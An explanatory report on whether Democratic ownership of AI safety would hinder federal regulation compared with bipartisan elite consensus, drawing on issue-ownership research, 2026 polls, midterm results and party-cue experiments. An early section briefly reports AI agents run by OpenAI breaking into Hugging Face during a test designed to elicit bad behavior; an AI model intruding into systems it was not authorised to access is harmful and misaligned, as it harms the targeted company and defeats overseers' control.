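# Would one-party ownership of AI safety be worse than elite bipartisan consensus?

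## What do one-party ownership and elite bipartisan consensus mean?

AI safety regulation aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. It can require testing, outside audits or reports of dangerous incidents, and some proposed rules would let officials halt a model. Congress has so far left such regulation to the states. People who want a federal law disagree about how to get one. Some want one party, in practice the Democrats, to campaign on AI safety as its own cause. Others want the leaders of both parties to agree on it quietly, before voters come to see it as a partisan issue. Most of the evidence on which political strategy is better comes from political science and from the history of American laws on health, labor and climate.

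### What AI companies would have to do

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 gives AI companies 15 days to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1m, according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*. New York followed three months later with the RAISE Act. It requires "frontier" labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose any breaches, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

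A reporting rule is mild because it matters only after something has gone wrong, and only if the law's wording covers the event. In the best-known incident of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. California's law did not cover the break-in because it happened during a test meant to elicit bad behavior.

Other proposals go further. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before a model's release, mandatory incident reports, and enforceable safety standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. One House bill would let the Commerce Department suspend models that pose an imminent "catastrophic" risk. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported new California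 proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs. So "an AI safety law" can mean a report due within two weeks or the power to switch a model off, and a political strategy that succeeds in passing the first kind of law may never pass the second.

### Issue ownership

The idea that parties "own" issues dates from the 1980s, but its standard American statement is *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996). John Petrocik argues that candidates campaign most on the problems their party has the better reputation for handling, and that voters concerned about those problems then lean toward that party. He compared news reports, voters' lists of important problems, and their votes in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates did stress different problems, and voters' concerns helped to predict their votes even after Petrocik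 accounted for the usual predictors.

According to Petrocik, a party owns an issue when it has a reputation among voters for being better able to "handle" it. Stubager and Slothuus (2012), in *What Are the Sources of Political Parties' Issue Ownership?*, quote his explanation that this reputation comes from "a history of attention, initiative, and innovation" toward the problem. When a war goes badly or unemployment rises, voters blame the party in power, and its opponents get what Petrocik called a "lease" on the issue, which can lapse when conditions change. A reputation based on a party's ties to particular social groups lasts much longer. In this report, ownership means the lasting kind, where voters associate a party with an issue and trust that party more to handle it. Anger at a sitting president over an AI accident could give the other party a lease without giving it ownership.

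Pollsters measure ownership by asking which party is better able to handle an issue. Many people simply name the party they already like. Stubager and Slothuus tested how much party loyalty shapes the answers by surveying 4,018 Danes after the 2007 election. Loyalty was the strongest influence on most issues, but voters' policy attitudes, their judgment of recent performance and their sense of which social groups a party represents each also had an independent effect. In the United States, Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) found that reminding people of a party's ownership now affects only independents, because partisans already think their own side is more competent on these issues.

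*Partisan Priorities*, by Patrick Egan, gives the most thorough account of how a party earns ownership of an issue, drawing on four decades of poll questions. Egan tested three explanations: voters might prefer the owner's policies, they might have seen better results when the owner governed, or they might have noticed that the owner makes the issue a priority. The evidence supported only the third. Americans do not particularly like the policies of the party that owns an issue, and conditions do not measurably improve when it holds power. But that party does pass major laws and spend money on the issue, and voters give it credit for doing so. If Egan is right, a party would come to own AI safety by legislating and spending on it year after year, and a popular bill or a good campaign line would not be enough.

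Egan limits the idea to what he calls consensus issues, where nearly everyone shares the goal, such as clean air, safe streets or lower taxes. Abortion and guns fall outside it because no stance on them improves a party's image with everybody. AI safety looks like a consensus issue in its goal, since almost everyone wants to avoid catastrophe. It could stop being one if voters came to see the safety rules as an attack on growth or American power.

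Scholars also disagree about how stable issue ownership is. Egan found that the parties mostly own the same issues now as in the 1970s, while Stubager and Slothuus cite studies that found more change than the theory predicts.

### Elite bipartisan consensus

"Elite" here is a neutral term for the people who decide what a party does in government, mainly leading legislators and senior officials. An elite bipartisan consensus exists when these people in both parties agree on a policy, whether or not voters care about it. The agreement need not be secret, but it often gets little publicity because nobody campaigns on it.

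People have claimed this sort of consensus for AI safety. The Atlantic's *Where’s the AI Culture War?* (2023) supported its claim that AI had stayed nonpartisan partly by noting that Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican speaker of the House, agreed with a left-wing Biden appointee that AI was a priority. Center for AI Policy's *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks* (2024) based its claim on statements by President Biden and by Ivanka Trump, who held no office at the time. These remarks show that prominent people in both camps thought the subject was important, but not that they agreed on what a company must do and who may punish it.

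The Senate came somewhat closer. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organized nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators and formed a bipartisan working group. The group's agreement was mostly about spending. In 2024 it recommended at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and build safeguards around it. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* notes that little followed.

Cross-party agreement can also form among people who do not lead their parties. At a rally in Washington in September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon both called for urgent laws to slow AI down. Around the same time, President Trump called the risks a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson warned against hasty regulation. An alliance of Sanders and Bannon may put pressure on party leaders, but it does not replace agreement between those leaders.

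### Reputation, votes and voters

Arguments about whether AI is "becoming partisan" tend to run together three different facts:

- which party voters trust on the issue, which is ownership;
- how members of Congress vote on a particular bill;
- how far apart Republican and Democratic voters are in what they want.

A party-line law passes with votes from one party and almost none from the other. A bipartisan law passes with votes from a majority, or at least a large share, of each party. Polarization means how far apart the parties are and how united each one is. It may be high among politicians and low among voters.

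A party can own an issue even when both parties vote for the same bill on it. Americans consistently told pollsters between 1981 and 2012 that Republicans were better able to handle taxes. Yet in 1990 President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, agreed to a bipartisan bill that raised taxes and cut spending, and his party kept its reputation on the issue. According to Egan, conservatives blamed the deal for Bush's defeat in 1992, and over the next twenty years no Republican in Congress voted for a broad-based tax increase. Health care is a less bitter example. Democrats own that issue, but two of the coverage expansions that Egan lists among their achievements, in 1996 and 1997, passed when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress.

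On AI, the two parties have voted together and their voters hold similar views, but their leaders are further apart than their voters. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) recounts. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. Leaders can also change voters' views, because many people take their position on an unfamiliar subject from a party cue, a signal of where their party stands. COVID had no partisan meaning when it first appeared, and The Atlantic describes how Republican rhetoric playing down the virus helped to open a partisan gap.

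### What a federal bill has to clear

A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. In the Senate, a minority can use the filibuster to prolong debate on most bills until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, which is called cloture. The bill then goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if all members vote.

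Democrats won 56 Senate seats in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). So they would need at least four senators from outside the party to end debate and eleven to override a veto.

### Four ways to be worse

Whether one-party ownership would be "worse" depends on what one measures, and four measures cover most of what people argue about.

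The first is the chance that a law passes. Gridlock, Congress's failure to change policy on an issue on its agenda, is common even when members of both parties favor action. For example, a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly.

Laws also differ in strength, meaning how much they change what companies may do. Supporters often weaken a bill to win votes. Brad Carson, whose group Public First Action campaigns for AI regulation with money from the AI company Anthropic, told Hindustan Times that supporters may have to compromise on how easily the government can shut down an errant model. They may also have to choose between a bill on existential risks alone and one that also covers issues such as liability and children's use of chatbots.

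Durability is how long a law stays in force, funded and enforced, with its main provisions intact. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had very little durability, since Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. A president can rescind an executive order alone, but repealing a law requires passing another law.

Enforcement should be measured separately because officials can neglect a law from its first day. Wiblin wants Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office he thinks is likely to run AI regulation. Without staff to enforce it, an audit requirement would do little. Trump controls the executive branch until January 2029, so even a law passed over his veto would depend on his appointees to carry it out.

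A bill can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A weak bill may pass easily and last for decades, while a strong one may lose its budget two years after it passes.

### The two positions

One argument against one-party ownership is that neither party can pass an ordinary AI safety bill alone, so anything that makes the other party less willing to vote for one does direct harm. Republican voters now want much the same thing as Democratic voters, but that agreement may not survive a campaign in which AI safety is a Democratic slogan. Lilliana Mason, a political scientist who studies polarization, told The Atlantic that politicization comes mainly from what leaders say. The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* uses climate change as a warning. It argues that protecting the planet for one's children was as universal an appeal as anyone could devise, yet industries that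 stood to lose spent decades and billions on making it a left-wing cause. AI companies and their investors have the money to do the same. Ownership would also give activists control of the issue, and Egan finds them especially rigid on issues their party owns. It would also make repealing AI safety laws a symbolic win for the next Republican majority. Agreement between leaders avoids these problems. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* suggests annual bipartisan briefings, so that politicians share a set of facts before either party has a position to defend. Wiblin thinks that some measures already popular in both parties might get 70 or more votes in the Senate, which is more than the Senate needs to override a veto.

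The case for one-party ownership starts with the failures of quiet bipartisan agreement. While Schumer led the Senate, bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk AI systems and personal data all had support from both parties, and all of them failed. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away, but *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) also blames the closed doors, which left the press and the public with little idea of why Congress needed to act. In The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*, a former Biden aide admits that the White House staff wrote AI policy without a real mandate from the public, and the next administration quickly dismantled it. On this view, a consensus among leaders is weak because no politician loses a seat when it produces nothing, whereas a party that owns the issue has something to lose. Democrats pursued wider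 health coverage from Truman to Obama despite repeated defeats, and Egan's evidence is that parties in power legislate on the issues they own. Voters can also see whom to blame, since *Party Polarization, Party Brands, and Responsible Party Government* (Jones) argues that a party's conduct in Congress now shapes what citizens think of its capacity to govern. A committed party can have a strong bill ready, with the shutdown power still in it, when an accident or an election makes passage possible. And since Trump already opposes binding rules, Democrats who stay quiet may be protecting a consensus that Republican leaders have left.

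## Does either party own AI safety in December 2026?

Neither party owns AI safety yet, if ownership means a lasting reputation among voters for handling the problem. Democrats probably have an advantage on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. Several of their strategists now speak as if the party owned the whole subject, but the evidence for that is thin so far. Most voters in both parties want more regulation, hardly anyone names AI unprompted as the country's main problem, and autumn polls conflict on which party voters trust more.

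### Support for regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults between February 17 and March 20 on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties said "too little" (77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans), and few said "too much" (9% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans). The parties differed mainly in how many said "about the right amount", which was 39% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats.

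That 24-point gap shrinks to four in Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* (April 2026 or earlier), in which 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said there should be more regulation to limit AI's potential negative impact on society. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two gaps. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, and in early 2026 that meant Trump's government. A Republican who wants strict rules may hesitate to say that a Republican president has done too little.

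People's expectations of AI divided them more than party did. In Annenberg's survey, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country over the next ten years said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. The second figure is rough because only 84 people expected a very positive effect.

In two surveys, voters in both parties also favored federal AI rules over state rules by a wide margin. Annenberg found that 57% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead, while 15% of each party preferred the states. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found more support for federal regulation among Trump voters (59%) than Harris voters (51%), so the surveys differ on which party favors it more.

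None of these questions covered audits, shutdown powers or any other particular duty. A Republican and a Democrat who both want "more regulation" might disagree about a bill that lets an official switch off a model.

### How much voters care

For its monthly *Most Important Problem* series, Gallup asks people to name the country's top problem without giving them a list. In September 2026, 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers and technology.

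Two months later, exit polls seemed to show the opposite. In NBC News' poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of all voters called them a crucial factor and another 33% a major one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

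These results are compatible because Gallup asks people to name a problem themselves, while the exit pollsters named it for them. Voters can care a good deal about an issue and still think of inflation, corruption and the president first. An issue that people rate as important when a pollster names it can help decide a close race, but it is less likely to make voters punish a member of Congress for doing nothing.

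The exit polls are also weaker evidence about AI safety than they seem. MeriTalk describes the NBC question as covering both AI and data centers, while Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as a question about data centers. Either way, a voter angry about electricity prices and a voter afraid of losing control of a powerful model would have given the same answer. The two worries overlap. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose a data center in their community, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for a fear of being replaced. But people can worry about their jobs or power bills without having an opinion on safety testing.

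The 26-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the NBC poll is wider than either gap in support for regulation. Democratic candidates had spent months attacking data centers, so some of their voters may have picked up the issue from the campaign and then cited it as a reason for their vote. Opposition to data centers still crosses party lines. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community, and CBS found that most Republicans did too, even as they voted for Republican candidates.

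### Which party voters trust

In Navigator's survey, 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans more. A majority trusted neither or did not know, so neither party was close to owning the issue.

By September more voters had picked a side, but they had split almost evenly. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, a lead within the margin of error. Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. People tend to credit whichever party they already like, so a party's lead on one issue means little unless compared with its leads on others. Democrats led on every other issue in the poll, including the economy and immigration (by 7 points each) and the deficit (by 10), which made AI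 their weakest issue seven weeks before they won both chambers of Congress.

By contrast, an Economist/YouGov poll of nearly 1,500 voters, taken only days later, found that likely voters trusted Democrats more on AI. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports this result but not the size of the lead. Opinion may have shifted between the two polls, since people inside the AI companies were warning of disaster that month and Trump was attacking the "doomers" online. Differences in wording or sampling could just as easily explain the conflicting results.

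A Hart Research exit poll found a much larger Democratic lead, 21 points among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The advocacy group Climate Power released that figure, which covers only AI data centers. The voters polled had also just given Democrats a landslide, so the party's lead on almost any issue would have looked large that week.

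Annenberg instead asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on a series of subjects. On regulating AI, 24% of adults said about the same, more than for any of the seven other subjects in the published results, and compared with only 11% for the economy. Still, 73% of Democrats thought Harris would have done better on AI, and 68% of Republicans thought she would have done worse. Few of them can have compared the two politicians' AI policies in detail, so most were probably answering from party loyalty. That loyalty could turn a fairly open issue into a partisan one once the parties' positions become familiar.

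Among voters, then, Democrats have at most what Petrocik called a lease on the issue. If they did pull ahead on AI, it happened within a few months, in a year when nearly everything favored them, and largely because of what Trump said. A Republican nominee in 2028 whose views differ from Trump's could end that lead.

### The Democrats' claim

Democratic strategists say the lead is real. Rob Flaherty is a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who want more AI regulation. He told the Associated Press that the subject was a "jump ball" at the start of the election cycle, because voters did not know whom to trust, but that Democrats now have the lead, thanks to Trump. *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026), which reports his comments, also quotes the data analyst David Shor, who thinks a new political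 issue is emerging. Rishi Bharwani of Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for tech regulation, told Mills and Curi much the same as Flaherty and also used the phrase "jump ball".

Both men work for organizations that want Democrats to invest in the issue, and neither story cites a poll showing voters' trust moving from one party to the other. Shor also called AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. This partly weakens the case that one party owns the issue, because a Republican who embraced regulation could compete for those voters.

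The claim is stronger as a description of Democratic politicians. Reset Tech commissioned a count of nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 21 possible presidential candidates from January 1 to October 15. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, where it now ranks second to jobs and the economy. But the mentions clustered around data centers and phone bans in schools. A governor who regularly talks about phones in classrooms is building a reputation on technology that may have little to do with whether a company tests its models.

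The midterms gave Democrats more power than they have had in years. *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026) reported on December 4 that they had won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173. The other two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12, according to *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory* (Yoon, 2026). Earlier counts were 258 because races in Minnesota and Tennessee were still open. Democrats will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, sees the result as a mandate because, she argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), candidates who promised rules on AI won.

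Many did, but so did Democrats of nearly every kind. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* attributes the wave to high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, named affordability, healthcare and immigration as the issues that would anger Americans if Congress failed to act. His party plans early votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance subsidies. If Egan is right that parties earn ownership by making an issue a legislative priority, AI's absence from Jeffries' list matters more than a surge of posts on X.

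Democrats also lack a common position to be known for. The day after the election Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed with her. MeriTalk's survey of new members turned up more modest ideas and some unrelated ones:

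- Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration.
- Manny Rutinel, a representative-elect from Colorado, proposes mandatory reports of critical safety incidents, independent reviews before major releases, and protection for whistleblowers.
- James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, has called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for retraining workers whom AI might displace.

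A voter who associated Democrats with AI after hearing all this would know that the party was worried and wanted to act. That may be enough for ownership on Egan's account, but it doesn't settle which bill the party should pass, which Democrats are already arguing about.

### Where Republicans stand

The sharpest contrast is with President Trump, who has written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI. He opposes guardrails, arguing that the United States must win a race with China. Vice President JD Vance takes a similar position for more populist reasons. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he thinks heavy regulation could help China and also protect the biggest AI companies from smaller competitors. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, Vance said the request felt like a "Trojan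 horse".

Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican representative from Pennsylvania, drew the opposite conclusion from the same request. In CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, he says companies are asking for regulation because they know guardrails are needed and fear losing ground to rivals without them. He wants Congress to act and other countries, including China, to accept similar limits. But Fitzpatrick lost his seat in November, so one of the clearer Republican advocates for AI safety will be gone before the new Congress votes.

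Other Republicans remain involved, with narrower aims. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has introduced a bill to make AI developers and operators liable for harm. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee sponsored the 2025 amendment that removed the proposed ban on state AI laws. Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York told MeriTalk that protecting Americans and keeping the country's lead in AI should be a bipartisan priority. His examples, though, were about helping cyber defenders use AI, and he also wants to leave American companies "room to lead". Outside Congress, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has been among the most vocal Republican supporters of state regulation, and the Associated Press notes that many expect him to run for president again.

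These Republicans have no shared program. A senator who wants companies to pay damages after an accident may not want a federal agency to approve models before release. But their party has not settled on opposing AI rules the way it settled on opposing tax increases after 1990. Mills and Curi describe Republicans as caught between worried voters and Trump's embrace of the industry.

That pressure worked quickly in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but during the campaign he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Attorney General Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, also changed his position, but both men lost. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told voters that his pause existed "in name only", and the group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Other Republicans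 could conclude that they should move earlier and more convincingly, or that Democrats will get the credit whatever Republicans do.

### Executive orders and federal bills

The parties' records differ most clearly in the White House. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration then tried to block state AI laws, first through the ten-year ban that the Senate voted 99–1 to remove and then through a defense bill. After both attempts failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge the laws. In a legislative framework published in 2026, the White House asked Congress to replace them with a single national standard.

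The two presidents therefore took nearly opposite positions, and a voter who judged the parties by their presidents could reasonably conclude that Democrats were the party of AI rules. The parties are less clearly divided in Congress, where Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act together in the summer of 2026. The bill sets safety and transparency requirements for the most advanced AI developers.

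Trahan uses both strategies in her essay. She claims the issue for Democrats in the title and accuses Republicans of trying to wipe out state protections. Yet her first recommendation is that Congress turn an "emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk" into law through the FRONTIER Act. She now calls the bill's original requirements "table stakes", the minimum for taking part in the debate, and she is rewriting it to do considerably more. Under her revision, independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI labs, and developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents. If a company failed to control a catastrophic risk, the government could order specific corrections or pause the model.

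Trahan says the earlier version was the best supporters could hope for in a Republican Congress. Her rewrite moves from disclosure toward direct control, and Obernolte's name on the original does not commit him to the changes. The additions will be an early sign of whether the larger Democratic majority makes bipartisan bills stronger or turns them into Democratic ones. Other proposals include kill switches to shut down a model in an emergency.

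Democrats in Congress talk about AI safety more than Republicans do and generally ask for more, but the issue is not theirs alone. As of December, the deeper disagreement is between the president and members of both parties. The 260 Democrats in the House are 30 short of the number needed to override his veto if everyone votes.

### The states

Democrats come closest to owning AI safety in the states, because they have passed laws there. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois has SB 315, which according to Trahan is the first law in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier labs. Democrats hold the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three states. California will also soon begin certifying the independent evaluators who work with the labs, and New York's governor wants to extend the RAISE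 Act.

These laws are not party-line just because Democrats control the states that passed them, and there has been some interest in Republican states too. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced an AI safety bill with transparency requirements for the industry. The Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed the bill. Fiefia called it disappointing that an "unelected federal bureaucrat" would discourage states from dealing with their own problems. The list of states with safety laws therefore partly reflects White House pressure, and it may understate how many Republican legislators would vote for such a law.

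Data centers have made AI a political issue well beyond Democratic territory. Voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on them in November, and by Trahan's count they chose limits in all but one. Democrats who took a hard line against data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Their promises are mostly about land, power and water. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data center construction in Texas, which would slow the industry without requiring any company to test a model.

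## Does one party's ownership of an issue turn the other party against it?

Democratic ownership of AI safety would probably make some Republicans more hostile to it, but the research doesn't show that ownership alone would have this effect. People judge a policy very differently once they know which party supports it, and a president's involvement tends to divide the Senate. There is less evidence on whether one party's campaign for a policy can drive away the other party's voters before their own leaders oppose it.

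### How the backlash is supposed to work

Suppose Democrats make mandatory audits of AI models a main theme of their 2028 campaign. Passing an audit bill would let them boast of keeping a promise, so Republican leaders would have a reason to oppose the bill even if they had no objection to audits. Reporters would quote both sides, and people who had never thought about audits would learn that Democrats want them and Republicans don't. Many would side with their party. Republican members of Congress who might have voted for audits would then have to answer to primary voters who opposed audits.

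One party's ownership of an issue is more likely to turn the other party against it when the issue is technical. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that when the science is far beyond what voters can check themselves, they use signals from their party and preferred news outlets as mental shortcuts. Few voters could judge whether a company had tested a model properly, so the same reasoning should apply to AI safety.

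Instead of opposing the policy, the rival party can compete for the issue, as Greg Abbott tried to do with data centers in Texas, or ignore it. Petrocik's theory suggests the party will ignore it, because candidates prefer to talk about their own party's strengths. If Republicans said little about AI, their voters would hear few Republican arguments against audits and might keep supporting audits. But Republican senators would also have little reason to spend time on a Democratic bill.

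### What owners do with an issue

Ownership can also change a bill's contents. Egan found that politicians tend to ignore public opinion when they make policy on the issues their party owns, because the parties are especially rigid on those issues. The owner's reputation comes from making the problem a priority, so the party can move away from the average voter without losing that reputation.

A Democratic Party that owned AI safety might therefore drift from audits toward the pause on advanced AI that Representative Ansari wants. Republicans would then have reasons to vote no that were unrelated to the party label. If Obernolte withdrew his support for the FRONTIER Act after Trahan's rewrite, it would be hard to tell whether he objected to the new powers or to Democrats taking the credit. Egan's evidence is about how parties in office handle the issues they own, so it suggests how they might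 provoke the other party but doesn't measure how often they do.

### Presidents and the Senate

The best evidence that politicians oppose a policy because of who would benefit comes from research on presidents. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), later a chapter of her book *Beyond Ideology*, the political scientist Frances Lee examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. She argues that a president is the most visible leader of his party, so his successes help its other politicians and can hurt their opponents. Senators in both parties therefore have a stake in whether he wins, whatever the bill contains.

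Presidents often take up issues that already divide the parties, which would make presidential involvement look more divisive than it is. To account for this, Lee controlled for the content of the issue and analyzed ideologically divisive issues separately. Even then, the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda than on other items.

Her result is easiest to see on issues where neither party had a clear ideological position. Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reports that 39% of those issues ended in party-line votes in the Senate, but 56% did when the president had taken a position. Researchers usually call a vote party-line if most Democrats oppose most Republicans, a much looser test than the near-unanimity of a party-line law. Even when the president had taken a position, 44% of these issues did not end in party-line votes.

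Mother Jones also raises the possibility that polarization leads presidents to take more positions. Lee's controls address part of this objection, but they can't fully rule out that a president speaks up just as a bill is becoming contentious for other reasons.

Trump already opposes binding rules on AI. If Lee is right, his opposition should divide the Senate whether or not Democrats campaign on the issue, so Democratic silence would remove only part of the pressure on Republican senators. That pressure has limits, since nearly every Republican senator voted to strip the ban on state AI laws that Trump's administration wanted. Lee's finding is a clearer warning about 2029, when a Democratic president might make AI safety a personal cause. It applies less to the next two years, because a party that holds only Congress has no leader as visible as a president.

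### Party labels and welfare plans

Voters' reactions are easier to study, because an experimenter can change the party label on a policy without changing the policy. Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) reports four such experiments on American students with firm party loyalties.

The first study involved 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who had said they felt strongly about welfare. Each read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance and a guaranteed job when benefits ended after eight years. Others read about a strict plan that paid $250 a month, with partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Both plans were more extreme than nearly any real program at the time. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House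 Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse. All the students then rated their plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

| Students and plan | Democrats support it | Republicans support it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, strict plan | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, strict plan | 3.00 | 4.86 |

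Liberals preferred a harsh plan backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans, while conservatives preferred the generous Republican-backed plan to the harsh Democratic-backed one. Across both plans, support from their own party raised liberals' average rating from 3.15 to 5.46 and conservatives' from 2.69 to 5.49.

In another experiment, 31 conservatives saw both plans side by side. Without party labels, they preferred the strict plan, by 4.71 to 3.00. Those told that Republicans supported the generous plan and Democrats the strict one preferred the generous plan, by 5.00 to 3.57. Both groups said they had read with equal care, and they remembered about as many details, so the labels had not simply made people stop reading.

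The last experiment suggests that a party label can change what people think a policy involves. Cohen gave 49 liberals a report on a job-training program and asked them to write an editorial for or against it, which they believed would go to policymakers. Without a label, 76% wrote in favor. When the report added that Democrats opposed the program and Republicans supported it, 71% wrote against. In this second group, 54% described the program as mainly stringent, for example as a source of menial work, compared with 16% of those who saw no label. Similarly, a Republican who first hears of AI audits as a Democratic idea might picture officials controlling research, while someone who hears of them without a label might picture a safety inspection.

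The students said that the details of the policy and their own philosophy had shaped their views, and that their party had mattered little. They thought party mattered a lot to other people, especially their opponents. So Republicans who turned against a Democratic AI bill would probably say they opposed its contents, and sincerely believe it.

These were small studies of undergraduates. Cohen points out that students' opinions may be easier to change than those of older adults, but their party loyalties may also be weaker, so the studies could overstate or understate the effect. The reports the students read also described nearly united parties. Republican politicians are not united on AI, so Republican voters get a much less consistent signal than Cohen's students did.

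The polls in which Republicans and Democrats both favor more AI regulation resemble the part of his experiments without party labels, because respondents aren't told which party backs the policy. Their agreement may disappear when they learn that Democrats are behind a particular bill.

### Following one's own party or rejecting the other

Cohen's reports generally told readers where both parties stood, so a conservative who disliked a plan might have been following Republicans or recoiling from Democrats. Cohen says his design cannot separate the two. If Republican voters mainly follow Republican leaders, Democrats can campaign on AI safety without greatly reducing those voters' support for it, so long as enough Republican leaders support it too. But if Republican voters recoil from Democrats, the campaign itself reduces their support.

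In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tried to separate these effects for climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014. They also used software to measure how often news coverage over the same period carried signals from politicians of each party. Those signals, especially the ones from Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. They conclude that Democratic leaders' messages caused a backlash.

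However, a link between two trends is weak evidence of cause, and 14 years contain at most 56 quarterly readings. A major climate bill, for instance, would put more Democrats in the news and also give Republicans something specific to dislike. To test causation more directly, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment with party signals on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The results support their account, but these workers are not a random sample of voters.

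Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, agrees that conservatives doubt global warming largely because of what political leaders and commentators say. In an experiment and in comparisons over time and across countries, he found that public opinion moved with the amount of ideological messaging. That finding fits either explanation, since a conservative who follows the news hears warnings from Democrats as well as doubts from conservatives.

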